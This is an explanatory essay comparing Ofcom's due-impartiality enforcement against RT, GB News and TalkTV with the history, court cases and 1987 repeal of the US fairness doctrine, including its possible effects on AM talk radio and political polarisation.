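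Ofcom lost on the seemingly precise rule about politicians but won on the vaguer-looking standard of "due impartiality". The High Court had explained in the RT case that it would give particular regard to Ofcom's expertise on whether a programme was duly impartial, but would decide for itself what the law allowed Ofcom to consider. A vague standard leaves more to the regulator's judgment, so it is harder to challenge in court. It also gives broadcasters little help in working out in advance what they may do.

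### What delay and defiance cost

| | First broadcast | Breach decision | Fine | Latest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT | March 2018 | December 2018 | £200,000 (July 2019) | October 2021, upheld |
| GB News, Rees-Mogg | May 2023 | March 2024 | None | February 2025, quashed |
| GB News, Sunak | February 2024 | May 2024 | £100,000 (October 2024) | December 2026, upheld |

Ofcom ruled fairly quickly on the Sunak programme, publishing its breach decision after 14 weeks, two days before Sunak called the general election. Voters who followed media news could have learned of the decision before polling day.

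The penalty took much longer. Ofcom sent GB News its preliminary view on a sanction in June 2024, gave it five extra weeks to respond, and held a hearing in September. GB News asked the High Court to halt the process. Mr Justice Chamberlain refused, citing a "significant public interest" in letting Ofcom finish and publish its decision, but he allowed the channel's challenge to the breach decision to go ahead. Ofcom agreed not to enforce the sanction until the court had ruled, so for more than two years, until long after the election, GB News did not have to pay the fine or broadcast the statement of findings.

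Stanley sees this as an example of legal process delaying effective regulation. The Rees-Mogg case is the best response to this criticism, because two unlawful decisions would have stood without judicial review. A faster procedure might keep the safeguard of judicial review, but Ofcom could not have imposed one on the court.

Enforcement also takes a lot of work. Ofcom's decisions on the RT programmes ran to nearly 200 pages, and its decision on the GB News fine ran to 56. After losing to GB News in 2025, Ofcom had to pay the broadcaster's legal costs. In its response to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), Ofcom confirmed that it held a figure for its own external legal spending on that case but declined to disclose it.

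The fines look small relative to the broadcasters' finances. Tobitt reported that GB News had revenue of £15.8 million in the year to May 2024, so its £100,000 fine was about 0.6% of a year's income. Its losses since launch had passed £100 million. RT received about $323 million from the Russian government in 2017. Under Ofcom's penalty guidelines, which the High Court quotes, fines should be high enough that managers see no profit in breaking the rules and paying the fine. This works on a business that wants to make money, but has less effect on a channel whose owners can absorb heavy losses or one that a foreign state funds for its own purposes.

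Ofcom could have imposed a larger fine, but 5% of GB News's entire revenue would have been only £790,000, and a much larger fine would have been harder to defend as a proportionate restriction on speech. The fine may also matter less than the finding of a breach. GB News spent more than two years fighting the Sunak decision, which suggests it minded having a breach on its record.

### Too harsh or too lenient?

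Some GB News supporters think Ofcom singles the channel out. After the 2025 ruling, spiked's *Ofcom’s vendetta against GB News has got to stop* (2025) welcomed a "resounding court victory". The more sustained criticism comes from people who think Ofcom does too little.

They allege that Ofcom holds the BBC to a strict standard and GB News to a relaxed one. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, gave them some support when she said that the standard for the BBC was different from the one for a channel with perhaps 4% or 5% of the audience. Good Law Project and Julian Petley, a media professor, threatened to sue. According to Good Law Project, Ofcom replied that her remarks were "informal" and that "the same rules and assessment process apply to all broadcasters".

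Both statements could be true. The Code requires Ofcom to consider the type of channel and what its audience expects, and the Court of Appeal noted that the likely size of the audience is also relevant. The same rule can therefore lead to different results for the BBC and GB News. But a channel that broadcasts one side every night will soon have viewers who expect that, and it is hard to say how far their expectations should excuse it. Ofcom recognised this danger in RT's case, where it accepted that viewers expected a Russian perspective but still required alternative views.

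A second complaint is about the distinction between news and current affairs, which lets politicians present programmes about the day's events. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports that Chris Banatvala, who wrote the original Broadcasting Code as Ofcom's founding standards director, calls the distinction false. He and Stewart Purvis counted the subjects in a week of the channel's evening programmes. Their count, which Steven Barnett cites against Ofcom, supports Banatvala on what these programmes cover.

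Since the 2025 ruling, however, Ofcom cannot ignore the distinction without rewriting Rule 5.3. The fairer criticism is that it had the chance to rewrite the rule and kept the old wording. Wiggin's *Politicians presenting the news* reports that Ofcom found the responses to its consultation "polarised".

Labelling a programme as current affairs rather than news doesn't settle whether it is impartial. A current affairs show presented by an MP must still be duly impartial. To show that Ofcom is failing to enforce this requirement, critics need evidence about who spoke, for how long and how the presenter treated them, which a count of the subjects covered cannot provide. Barnett's complaint about "punchball" guests is more relevant, and Ofcom could investigate it without deciding whether the programme is news.

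Ofcom defends its restraint largely on grounds of freedom of expression. In its decision on the GB News fine, it acknowledged that the law leaves little scope for restricting political speech and that it should act only where necessary. This is a good reason to be careful before finding a breach, but a weaker reason not to investigate, since the courts accepted the same principles in the RT case and still upheld RT's fine.

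The government has so far made no firm proposal. Mortimer reported that ministers told Byline Times in October 2026 that they were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who work as presenters. About a dozen politicians, including Nigel Farage, present programmes on GB News.

The High Court may rule on this first, in the TalkTV case. Ofcom originally decided that none of the complaints about the 11 programmes on transgender people warranted an investigation. In November 2025 it "exceptionally" withdrew those decisions and reconsidered the complaints, according to court papers by Good Law Project (2026). In March 2026 it opened only one investigation, into a programme presented by Ian Collins.

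Good Law Project challenged Ofcom's refusal to investigate the remaining complaints about TalkTV, and in November a judge let three of its four grounds proceed. Good Law Project argues that the programmes contained harmful or offensive material, that they misrepresented a Supreme Court ruling, and that presenters repeated their own views so often that they undermined due impartiality. The judge decided only that the arguments deserve a full hearing. If Good Law Project wins, Ofcom will probably have to reconsider the complaints, but it could still find that TalkTV complied.

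## How did the US fairness doctrine work?

The fairness doctrine required American stations to cover controversial issues of public importance and to air contrasting views on them. The FCC left nearly all the details to the stations and was supposed to step in only when a station had acted unreasonably. Many disputes were therefore about how far the FCC could second-guess an editor.

### From a ban on opinions to a duty to air them

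Both duties predate 1949, the year people usually give for the doctrine. In 1929 the FCC's predecessor, the Federal Radio Commission, held that the public interest required "free and fair competition of opposing views" on important issues. From 1941 to 1949, though, station owners could not broadcast their own views on those issues.

The ban came from the Mayflower decision. The Yankee Network had asked the FCC to renew the licence of a station that had broadcast its owners' political views. The FCC agreed, relying on the company's assurance that it had aired no editorials since September 1938, and announced that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate".

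Station owners pressed for the right to editorialise, as Pickard (2018) recounts in *The Strange Life and Death of the Fairness Doctrine*. Many progressives wanted to keep the ban on editorialising because they expected owners to use their stations against unions and minorities, and most of the listeners who wrote to the FCC agreed. Many reformers of the 1940s saw the fairness doctrine as a consolation prize for losing a stronger rule, though present-day reformers often treat it as a high point of American media policy.

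The FCC held eight days of hearings in 1948 and lifted the ban in June 1949. Its report, *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees*, set out the doctrine. The commissioners reasoned that an owner who could not editorialise could still hire commentators who shared his opinions. They thought the public had less to fear from an "open partisan" than from a "covert propagandist". Owners could now state their views if they also gave opponents a fair chance to reply.

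### Two duties and a lot of latitude

The doctrine required stations to devote a "reasonable percentage" of airtime to news and discussion of public issues, though the FCC set no minimum number of hours. Stations also had to give the public a reasonable opportunity to hear the opposing positions. Each station chose the issues, the format, the range of opinion and the speakers.

A station had to look for opponents rather than wait for them to ask for time. If it made a reasonable effort and they refused, it might have done enough, as long as it kept the offer open. The FCC worried that otherwise people who wanted no discussion of a subject could block a programme by refusing to take part. Ofcom is stricter, since a British broadcaster whose guest declines must still find some way to present the missing view.

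Some witnesses at the hearings feared that the FCC would end up judging the merits of the issues. The commissioners replied that if, for example, a station gave airtime only to supporters of a bill before Congress, the FCC could find fault without forming any view of the bill. This answer works well when one side is missing, but it helps less when both sides appeared and someone has to decide whether the second got enough coverage.

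The FCC judged whether a station had acted reasonably based on its overall record, and promised to forgive honest mistakes. Three commissioners who wrote separately thought this would not work well. Webster complained that station owners were entitled to know what they could and could not do, and would still be confused. Jones listed questions that the report had left unanswered, including whether replies had to be free, whether an opponent could reply in song, and whether it would count if other local stations had already aired the opposing view.

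Hennock thought the standard "virtually impossible" to enforce. The FCC had no good way to detect unfair programmes, and its only penalty was to take away the licence, perhaps long after the offence. She would have kept the ban on editorials until somebody found a better way to enforce fairness.

### What the FCC added later

In its 1963 Cullman ruling, the FCC answered Jones's question about money. A station that had aired one side of an issue had to air the other at its own expense if nobody would pay for the time. Otherwise, a rich sponsor could have paid to air one side and left the other unheard.

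In 1967 the FCC wrote two parts of the doctrine into detailed rules:

- **Personal attacks.** If a programme on a controversial issue attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group, the station had a week to notify them, send a tape, script or summary, and offer time to reply.
- **Political editorials.** If a station endorsed a candidate, it had 24 hours to notify the rivals and offer them a reply. If it opposed a candidate, it owed that candidate the same. A station that did either in the last 72 hours before election day had to give notice early enough for a reply to go out in time.

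The attack rule did not cover newscasts, news interviews, on-the-spot news coverage, attacks on foreigners, or candidates' attacks on each other. When the rule applied, the station could not choose who would present the other side. The U.S. Supreme Court later defended this restriction with John Stuart Mill's argument that people should hear opinions from those who actually believe them. A station that has just attacked someone is not well placed to present that person's defence.

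The FCC also extended the doctrine to advertising. After a lawyer named Banzhaf complained about WCBS-TV, the FCC sent the station a letter in June 1967 applying the doctrine to cigarette commercials (reprinted in Kahn, *Documents of American Broadcasting*). In *Banzhaf v. FCC* (1968), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Congress's 1965 cigarette labelling law did not take away the FCC's power to act. Stations then had to broadcast messages urging people to quit smoking.

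Once the FCC treated cigarette advertisements as one side of a controversy, it was hard to explain why other advertisements were different. The environmental group Friends of the Earth wanted a right of reply to advertisements for leaded petrol and cars that used a lot of fuel. The FCC eventually decided that the doctrine gave no right of reply to ordinary commercial advertising, according to Revolutions in Communication. That kept the doctrine manageable, but it makes the treatment of cigarette advertisements look more like an exception than the application of a principle.

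### Complaints and the burden of proof

The FCC relied mostly on complaints to enforce the doctrine. At first it sent each one to the station, collected a response and considered the matter when the licence came up for renewal. In 1962 it began to rule on complaints as they arose. A station found to have broken the rules had 20 days to tell the FCC how it would comply. The change made it more likely that a reply would be broadcast while people still cared about the subject, but it also drew the FCC into judging individual programmes.

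Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC, thought the change was a mistake. He wanted the FCC to go back to judging fairness at license renewal, and to act only against bad faith or reckless disregard of the duty. The D.C. Circuit's *National Broadcasting Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1974) sets out his argument. In one case he cited, the station won, but the decision came 21 months after the broadcast, and the station had spent about $25,000 on lawyers, as well as travel costs and a good deal of senior managers' time. The judges called his position serious but left it for another case.

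On paper the burden of proof favoured the station. The FCC had to find that the station's choices were unreasonable or made in bad faith, so the station did not have to show that they were the best ones. A charge of deliberate distortion needed outside evidence, for instance that the station had staged an event. But once opponents had assembled a substantial record of one-sided programmes, the station had to produce evidence of its own.

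### Red Lion

On 27 November 1964 WGCB, a Pennsylvania radio station licensed to the Red Lion Broadcasting Company, carried a 15-minute programme by the Reverend Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, the author of a book criticising Barry Goldwater, the losing Republican candidate in that month's presidential election. He said a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials, and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication and defended Alger Hiss, a former official accused of spying for the Soviet Union.

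Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered it to give him the time whether or not he would pay. Counsel explained to the Supreme Court that it did not matter whether the attack was true or whether the station had acted in good faith.

The D.C. Circuit upheld that order, but another appeals court struck down the 1967 rules on personal attacks and editorials. The U.S. Supreme Court took the two cases together and in June 1969 ruled for the FCC in both, without a dissent.

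Justice White's opinion began with the shortage of frequencies. If 100 people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn 90 away, so the First Amendment cannot give all 100 a right to a licence. The ten who succeed have no better constitutional claim than the others. The government could have made all the applicants share the frequencies, each broadcasting for part of the day or week. Requiring a station to give some time to a person it had attacked was a milder form of sharing. White concluded that "the right of the viewers and listeners" came before the right of the broadcasters.

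The broadcasters replied that the shortage was over, and FCC figures for August 1968 gave them some support. In the 100 largest markets, broadcasters were using or had claimed all 264 commercial channels in the VHF band, the established part of the television spectrum, but 84 of 297 in the newer UHF band were still free. White answered that existing stations owed their audiences and experience partly to the government, which had chosen them when there was less room. This argument is stronger than the shortage alone because it holds even when some channels are free. But it could justify regulation indefinitely, since the older stations would keep some of that advantage however many new ones opened.

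The broadcasters' other main argument was that the rules would have a chilling effect, because stations would avoid controversy if covering it meant giving free time to people they disliked. White called this "at best speculative". He cited a speech in which the president of CBS promised to keep covering controversial issues, which is weak evidence about how a small radio station would behave. He added that the FCC could use the first duty to make timid stations cover public issues, and that the Court could reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the amount or quality of coverage.

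The ruling was narrower than people often assume. The Court upheld the 1967 rules and the order about Cook, but expressly did not approve every aspect of the fairness doctrine. It did not decide whether the FCC could stop a station from broadcasting a particular programme, what would happen if the government's own view came to dominate broadcasting, or whether a shortage of money, rather than frequencies, would justify regulation. Five years later, the Court held that a state could not make newspapers print replies.

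### What was the programme about?

Someone had to define an issue before deciding whether a station had aired both sides of it. In September 1972 NBC broadcast *Pensions: The Broken Promise*, a documentary about people who had worked for years and ended up with no pension. One was Steven Duane, a warehouse foreman who lost all his pension credits when the supermarket chain he worked for closed the warehouse.

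Accuracy in Media, a group that complained about what it saw as biased news, told the FCC that the programme gave a "grotesquely distorted picture" of private pensions. NBC answered that the programme was about some problems in some pension plans. Nobody denied that those problems existed, so on that description there was no controversy to balance. But if the subject was the performance of the whole pension system, NBC had shown mostly one side.

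The FCC's staff ruled against NBC and the commissioners upheld the ruling, but the D.C. Circuit reversed it in September 1974. Judge Leventhal found that the FCC should have asked whether NBC's description of the programme was reasonable, instead of deciding for itself what the programme was about. To overrule NBC, the FCC would have had to show that reasonable viewers could not have seen the programme as NBC did.

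Leventhal compared the programme to an exposé of police officers who take bribes, which is not a report on the police in general. If every such report had to give equal attention to honest officers, nobody would watch it. He also counted the remarks about the whole system and found a few on each side. The presenter, Edwin Newman, had said there were many good plans, and a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers had called the overall record excellent.

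NBC submitted about 25 newspaper reviews, most of which described the programme much as NBC had. A few critics had taken it as a comment on private pensions generally, which was a plausible reading given the title and Newman's closing description of the situation as "deplorable". Leventhal himself wrote that he might have upheld the FCC's reading if the law had given the FCC, rather than NBC, the first say in defining the programme's subject.

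If the station defines the issue, it can describe its programme narrowly and owe nobody a reply, but if the regulator defines it, any report of wrongdoing can be treated as an attack on a whole industry. Leventhal accepted the risk of letting some unfair programmes through, which fits a doctrine that left editing to the stations.

His opinion did not last as a precedent. The court vacated it in December 1974 so that all its judges could rehear the case, then cancelled the rehearing, and vacated the judgment in July 1975. One D.C. Circuit judge objected to the cancellation and argued that the FCC had been right to find that the programme raised a controversial issue.

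### A station loses its licence

The case of WXUR, a station in Media, Pennsylvania, shows how much it took for the FCC to use the penalty Hennock had described. In 1965 a seminary led by Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist radio preacher, applied to take over the station. Local groups objected that he would use it to attack his opponents. The seminary promised airtime for other views and faiths, and the FCC then approved the sale and spelled out the duties that came with the licence.

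Within ten days, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Brandywine-Main Line Radio, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972), the new managers had replaced much of the promised entertainment with political commentary. In June they added Hargis's programme. A promised interfaith discussion started seven months late and consisted of students or teachers from the seminary interviewing fellow seminarians. The host of a daily phone-in cut off and insulted callers who disagreed with him.

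Nineteen parties opposed the renewal of WXUR's licence in 1966. Their evidence included fifteen days of monitored broadcasts, in which the station repeatedly aired one side of an issue and little or nothing of the other. WXUR then had to show what it had done to find opposing views, over either the whole licence period or another representative part of it. It could point to a few opposing remarks at other times, but could not say how much more it had broadcast on its own side.

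The hearing produced a record of nearly 8,000 pages. The examiner recommended renewal, partly because the station had a small staff and partly because other Philadelphia stations had aired different views. The FCC reversed him in July 1970, holding that each station had to meet the duty itself, and the court agreed. This answered another question Jones had raised in 1949, and British judges later gave RT the same answer. The FCC also held that hosts could harass their guests, but a station could not count a programme as balance if the host harassed only one side.

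The FCC said that any one of its several grounds for refusing renewal would have been enough. They included unfair coverage, repeated personal attacks without notice or an offer of reply, and misleading statements about the station's programme plans. Since WXUR had done all of these after an explicit warning, the case is weak evidence that ordinary one-sidedness would cost a station its licence. The court upheld the decision more than six years after WXUR had applied for renewal, which bears out Hennock's warning. Even so, the title of Friendly's chapter on the case, "Killing Gnats with a Sledgehammer", in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975), suggests that he thought the response was excessive.

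### Did the doctrine do what its defenders say?

Pickard argues the doctrine made broadcasters more alert to bias and gave communities a way to hold them accountable. His main example is WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, that opposed civil rights and lost its licence after activists challenged it. He concedes the doctrine's effectiveness is debatable.

The claim about accountability has good support. Cook, the churches and community groups that opposed WXUR, and the activists in Jackson had no stations of their own, yet they could make a licence holder answer them. People on both the left and the right used the doctrine. Revolutions in Communication lists both the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Phyllis Schlafly, who used it to get coverage for her campaign against the Equal Rights Amendment. The doctrine mainly helped people with the stamina to record two weeks of radio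 or pursue a case for years.

It is harder to know whether the doctrine improved what most stations broadcast. To avoid a complaint, one station might have invited an extra guest and another might have dropped the subject, and neither decision would have produced a case. Defenders also value the first duty, to cover public issues at all, but Red Lion, the pensions case and WXUR were all about the second. It is much harder to build a case around programmes a station never made than around a one-sided programme that a complainant can record.

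According to the D.C. Circuit, the pensions case was the first in which the FCC had found a broadcaster in breach over an investigative documentary about a serious social problem. That suggests the FCC usually showed restraint towards such journalism. But NBC spent almost two years defending one programme, for which it had sold only two and a half of the six available minutes of advertising. A smaller broadcaster would have had good reason not to make it.

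## Why was the fairness doctrine repealed, and what changed afterwards?

The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in August 1987 because it had concluded that the doctrine made stations avoid controversy and that the public no longer needed it. A court upheld the decision in 1989 without deciding whether the doctrine was constitutional. News and talk then spread quickly across AM radio. Repeal probably contributed, along with music's move to FM and the rise of nationally syndicated shows. The popular claim that repeal polarised the United States goes well beyond the evidence.

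### The FCC turns against its own rule

In 1974 the FCC reviewed the doctrine and found no credible evidence that it reduced coverage of controversial issues, but by 1985 the commissioners thought it did. Their chairman, Mark Fowler, had argued in a 1982 article that cable and satellite television were making the scarcity rationale obsolete.

The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) argued against the doctrine on the grounds that outlets had multiplied, that the doctrine led stations to avoid controversy, and that enforcing it drew officials into judging the content of programmes.

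The growth in outlets was the easiest to show.

| | 1949 | 1969 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio stations | 2,564 | 6,595 | 9,766 |
| Television stations | 51 | 837 | 1,208 |
| Homes with cable | 14,000 (1952) | 3.6 million | 38.7 million |

The share of homes with television that could receive five or more stations without cable rose from 59% in 1964 to 96% by 1984. The networks' share of the audience had fallen from 90% to 76%, so viewers were making some use of the new choice.

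The FCC also counted newspapers, magazines and even video cassettes as alternative sources. Defenders of the doctrine objected that television was the source people used and believed most. The FCC answered that the surveys behind this claim had let people name several sources, which it took as a sign that they could switch between them. This is a weak answer, since people can hear the same opinion from two sources. Counting stations has a similar weakness, because a town can gain several music stations without hearing any new views on local issues such as its school budget.

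To the argument that applicants still outnumbered frequencies, the FCC replied that a shortage could justify licensing without justifying supervision of what licensees broadcast.

### How a duty to cover controversy could reduce it

The argument about the chilling effect starts from an imbalance between the doctrine's two duties. Stations could satisfy the duty to cover public issues with very little coverage, and the FCC presumed that they had. It had upheld only one complaint under that duty, in 1976. The duty to air contrasting views applied even to issues that a station could safely have ignored. Each extra programme therefore brought a risk of complaints that a station could almost entirely avoid by leaving it out, so a cautious manager would air only the minimum.

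Even stations that won could spend a lot of time and money defending themselves, as Henry Geller had complained. Executives and news staff at KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent about 480 hours defending its coverage of a bond issue before the FCC cleared the station. NBC spent about $100,000 in legal fees over its pensions documentary.

Broadcasters supplied most of the evidence that such costs changed what they aired. Their trade association, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), submitted 45 accounts. A radio station in southern California had dropped a series on religious cults after its manager considered the cost of defending a complaint. A Pennsylvania station had cancelled a series on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith because it could not afford the complaints it expected from extremist groups. Journalists' groups told the FCC that a Houston television station had interviewed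 a former city official about police pay but refused to air his comments on firefighters' pay.

Dan Rather of CBS recalled that early in his career, journalists at the *Houston Chronicle*'s radio station worried about the FCC, while those at the newspaper did not.

The most convincing evidence for repeal came from people who wanted to keep the doctrine. The Public Media Center, which helped campaigners to use it, described a Californian campaign for a deposit on drinks containers. When the industry began to advertise against the deposit, the campaigners wrote to all 500 stations in the state to demand two free advertisements for every one the industry bought. They suggested that stations could avoid this by refusing the industry's advertisements. Fewer than a third of the stations sold the industry any airtime. In Miami, ten stations turned away tobacco industry advertising after an anti-smoking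 group sent similar letters. The Center may have exaggerated its success, but it had no reason to help the case for repeal.

These examples concern paid advertising on ballot measures, where the FCC's Cullman ruling could oblige a station to give the other side free time. The Glass Packaging Institute, a trade association that had struggled to buy such advertising, asked the FCC to modify Cullman and keep the rest of the doctrine. That would have dealt with the best-documented problem. The case for abolishing the whole doctrine depended more on the evidence about news and documentaries, which was thinner.

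### Was the evidence good enough?

Critics called the broadcasters' accounts self-serving anecdotes. The FCC replied that only broadcasters know why they drop a programme, and that admitting timidity could damage a station's reputation and invite trouble with its regulator. The second point is weak, because stations were making these admissions together, to a regulator already sceptical of the fairness doctrine.

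Black Citizens for a Fair Media, a campaign group, reviewed the NAB's examples, which it counted as 56, and dismissed 33. In eleven it found a complaint but no sign that the station had been deterred, and in six it thought the doctrine had brought the public more information. In *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989), the appeal over repeal, the D.C. Circuit judges noted that the FCC had never answered this analysis directly, but they did not find the group's reclassification compelling.

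Other critics said that some stations had misunderstood the rules, since their ordinary news coverage would have provided enough balance. The FCC reasonably replied that broadcasters are not lawyers, and that mistakes about the law still led managers to cancel programmes.

The NAB had also surveyed stations, though apparently about the narrower rule on political editorials. According to the Cato Institute, the NAB contacted 8,810 stations in October 1982, and 43% of the nearly 3,800 that responded said the rule inhibited them from editorialising. Most respondents did not report being inhibited, even though stations with a grievance were probably more likely to respond.

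Nobody produced a statistically valid study of the doctrine's effects. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged this but could not see what study the FCC should have done, because the doctrine had applied to every station since 1949 and there was nothing to compare them with. That is a fair reason for having no study, but the FCC also claimed that the doctrine's *net* effect was to reduce coverage. To establish that, it would have had to compare the programmes that stations dropped with the replies they aired only because of the doctrine. The judges were "frankly uncertain how anyone could be sure either way". The record supports the claim that the doctrine deterred some programmes, but not that it deterred more than it produced.

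### Officials with stopwatches

The objection to officials judging content does not depend on that calculation. James McKinney, whose FCC bureau handled fairness complaints, told the commissioners that his staff played tapes from a station that might be 2,000 miles away, tried to decide whether an issue was controversial there, and timed each side with stopwatches. They then had to judge what the words meant in context, for example whether an advertisement supported nuclear power or something related to it.

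Staff also had to review whether a station had reasonably decided which opinions were "significant" enough to need airing. The FCC thought this favoured established views over unorthodox ones. It now cited its own decision against WXUR as an example of the doctrine's harm, because the station had broadcast far more controversy than most. It also feared that politicians would use the doctrine against their critics.

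Defenders answered that the FCC rarely interfered. In 1984 it received 6,787 inquiries and complaints about fairness and passed few of them to stations for a response. The intrusion was therefore limited, but the FCC still had to make the judgments McKinney described in the cases that went ahead.

The FCC still kept the doctrine in 1985 because it was unsure whether Congress had made the doctrine law when amending the equal time rule in 1959. It also wanted to give Congress a chance to act.

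### From a footnote to a veto

The Supreme Court had already indicated that it might consider an argument like the FCC's. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), it struck down a ban on editorials by public stations that received federal funding. In footnote 11, the Court declined to rethink the scarcity rationale without "some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had made a revision necessary. In footnote 12, it said it would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the fairness doctrine reduced speech. The FCC quoted both passages in 1985 and addressed both in its findings.

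The question of whether Congress had written the doctrine into law came to court through a dispute over teletext, pages of text that broadcasters sent in an unused part of the television signal. The FCC had decided that the doctrine did not apply to teletext, according to a Justice Department brief. In September 1986 the D.C. Circuit held, in a case known as *TRAC*, that the doctrine was not part of the statute, which left the FCC free to drop it. The ruling displeased Congress. *After TRAC*, a media lawyer's column from the time, describes a proposed rider to a spending bill that would have made the FCC reconsider its 1985 findings.

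The case that ended the doctrine began in the summer of 1982, when WTVH, a television station in Syracuse, New York, ran advertisements calling the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that the station had not given viewers the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. The station's owner, Meredith Corporation, argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional. The FCC refused to rule on that, although it had just said much the same in a report.

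In *Meredith Corp. v. FCC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit held that the FCC could not ignore a constitutional defence to a policy it had made itself. The FCC had to either answer Meredith's argument or find that enforcing the fairness doctrine was against the public interest.

Congress tried to write the doctrine into law before it could be repealed. The Senate passed the bill by 59 votes to 31 (Voteview, *100th Congress > Senate > Vote 75*, 1987), one vote short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto on the same turnout. President Reagan vetoed the bill on 19 June 1987, and Congress did not override him. In his veto message (Reagan Library, 1987), he called such policing of journalists "unthinkable" in any other medium and argued that the First Amendment was meant to promote diverse views in public debate as a whole, rather than within each outlet.

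In August the FCC ruled for Meredith and abolished both duties, finding the doctrine unconstitutional as well as bad policy. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in February 1989 without deciding the constitutional question, deferring instead to the FCC's prediction about what would serve the public. *Red Lion* therefore survived, and the ruling left a later FCC or Congress free to try to bring the doctrine back.

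Chief Judge Wald agreed with the majority about the duty to air contrasting views but dissented about the duty to cover controversial issues at all. The FCC expected stations to cover such issues voluntarily once they no longer had to balance every issue they raised, and added that they still had to cover matters important to their communities. Wald pointed out that a station could do that and still avoid controversial issues. She wrote that the FCC had not identified any harm to the public from the duty to cover them, and she called its removal "deregulation running riot". She had the better argument, because nearly all the evidence of a chilling effect concerned the cost of replies.

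The rules on personal attacks and political editorials lasted another 13 years. The NAB had petitioned the FCC to repeal them in August 1980, and the FCC proposed doing so in 1983 but did not complete the repeal. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to abolish them. The FCC had adopted these rules together with the fairness doctrine, then failed to rule on requests to reconsider them after it had abandoned the doctrine (Magarian, 2012). In 2011 the FCC deleted the last of the doctrine's text from its rulebook, which had no effect on broadcasters.

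### What happened on AM radio

If the doctrine had been suppressing discussion, discussion should have increased after 1987. In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, the economists Hazlett and Sosa (1997) looked for such an increase in radio, where most stations keep to a format. They used an industry yearbook that listed formats nationwide from 1975 to 1995. The yearbook counted a format if a station broadcast it for more than 20 hours a week, so one station could have several. They sorted the formats into five groups, one of which, "information", covered news, talk, news/talk and public affairs.

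*"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998) reports the results again. Information made up 4.29% of AM formats in 1975 and 27.60% in 1995, and nearly 21 percentage points of that increase came after 1987. On FM the share rose only from 4.64% to 7.39%. A statistical test showed a significant change on AM after repeal, but little effect from an earlier deregulation in 1981, when the FCC dropped a guideline that AM stations should devote 8% of their airtime to non-entertainment programming. The paper does not apply the test to FM, because the yearbook had changed how it reported FM formats.

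This is better evidence than the broadcasters' testimony because it records what stations did. But a station whose hosts all agree counts the same as one that airs debates, so we can't tell from the figures whether listeners heard more points of view. Also, much of the later growth was in news/talk, a category the yearbook introduced only in 1990. And the doctrine ended for every station at the same time, so the study had no stations still under it to compare with the rest, the reverse of the problem the FCC had faced.

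Something else, such as the growth of FM, could therefore have caused the change. FM has better sound and had passed AM's share of listening by 1979. AM stations that were losing their music audience needed programmes that did not depend on sound quality, and talk was the obvious choice. Music fell from 90.8% of AM formats to 51.7% over the period. But FM alone doesn't explain the timing well, because information was still less than 7% of AM formats eight years after FM overtook AM.

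National syndication fits the timing better. A station that makes its own talk shows has to pay hosts and producers for every hour, but satellites let hundreds of stations share one show cheaply. Rush Limbaugh, the conservative host who became the format's biggest star, went national in August 1988, a year after repeal. He had been on the air in Sacramento since 1984, so the doctrine, which was still in force then, had not kept an opinionated host off local radio.

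Repeal and syndication came too close together for the format figures to separate their effects, and each may have helped the other. Under the doctrine, every station that carried Limbaugh would have had to provide contrasting views on the issues he raised, which would have raised the cost of a cheap show. When Congress considered restoring the doctrine under President Clinton, the talk-show hosts on a panel recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The 'Fairness Doctrine'* agreed that it would have a chilling effect. However, talk radio boomed in the 1990s while the personal attack rule was still in effect.

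Most likely, AM stations dropped music because of competition from FM, turned to syndicated talk shows because they were cheap, and found them less risky to air after repeal. Nobody has established how much each factor contributed. Talk radio might well have grown without repeal, but probably more slowly and with more effort to include opponents.

### Did repeal polarise the country?

For the repeal of the fairness doctrine to have changed the country's politics, it must have produced one-sided radio that would not otherwise have existed, that radio must have changed its listeners' politics, and the change must have been large enough to matter nationally.

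Talk radio had a large audience. In a 1993 Times Mirror Center poll that Hazlett and Sosa cite, one in six adults said they regularly listened to phone-in shows about current events and politics. But researchers have disagreed about how much Limbaugh changed opinions, and many of his listeners must have agreed with him already. The doctrine would not have made them hear contrasting views, since they could switch off the radio when those views came on.

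The timing also weakens the claim. Judging by votes in Congress, the parties had been moving apart since the 1970s, so repeal could have accelerated the trend but cannot have started it.

A bigger difficulty is that the doctrine applied to broadcasters and never governed national cable news channels or the internet. (According to the Cato Institute, the FCC did apply it in 1969 to programmes that local cable systems originated.) Fox News, which people often mention in this argument, started on cable in 1996. Keeping the doctrine would not have required Fox to air contrasting views unless Congress or the FCC had also extended it to cable channels. The same is true of websites and social media. If the doctrine had stayed in force, some partisan hosts and their audiences might have moved to cable or the internet sooner.

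None of this proves that repeal had no effect. A good test would follow the same people from before 1987 into the 1990s and compare those who gained a partisan talk station with similar people who did not. The difference in access would also have to be accidental, for instance because hills blocked the signal in one county and not the next. Otherwise, stations may have chosen places where people already wanted such programmes. Even a clear result would measure only the effect of talk radio, so blaming repeal would also require an estimate of how much of that radio the doctrine would have prevented.

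## How have those in power used impartiality rules against broadcasters?

American presidents of both parties have used broadcasting rules to punish critics or get kinder coverage, often without a formal ruling against any station. Democrats did it in the 1940s and 1960s, and Richard Nixon's White House copied them. Since 2025 the FCC has aimed its powers mostly at networks that President Trump dislikes. British governments can put pressure on the BBC less directly, by setting its funding and writing its charter. But the American rules also helped viewers in Mississippi remove a station that shut out supporters of civil rights.

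### Kennedy, Johnson and right-wing radio

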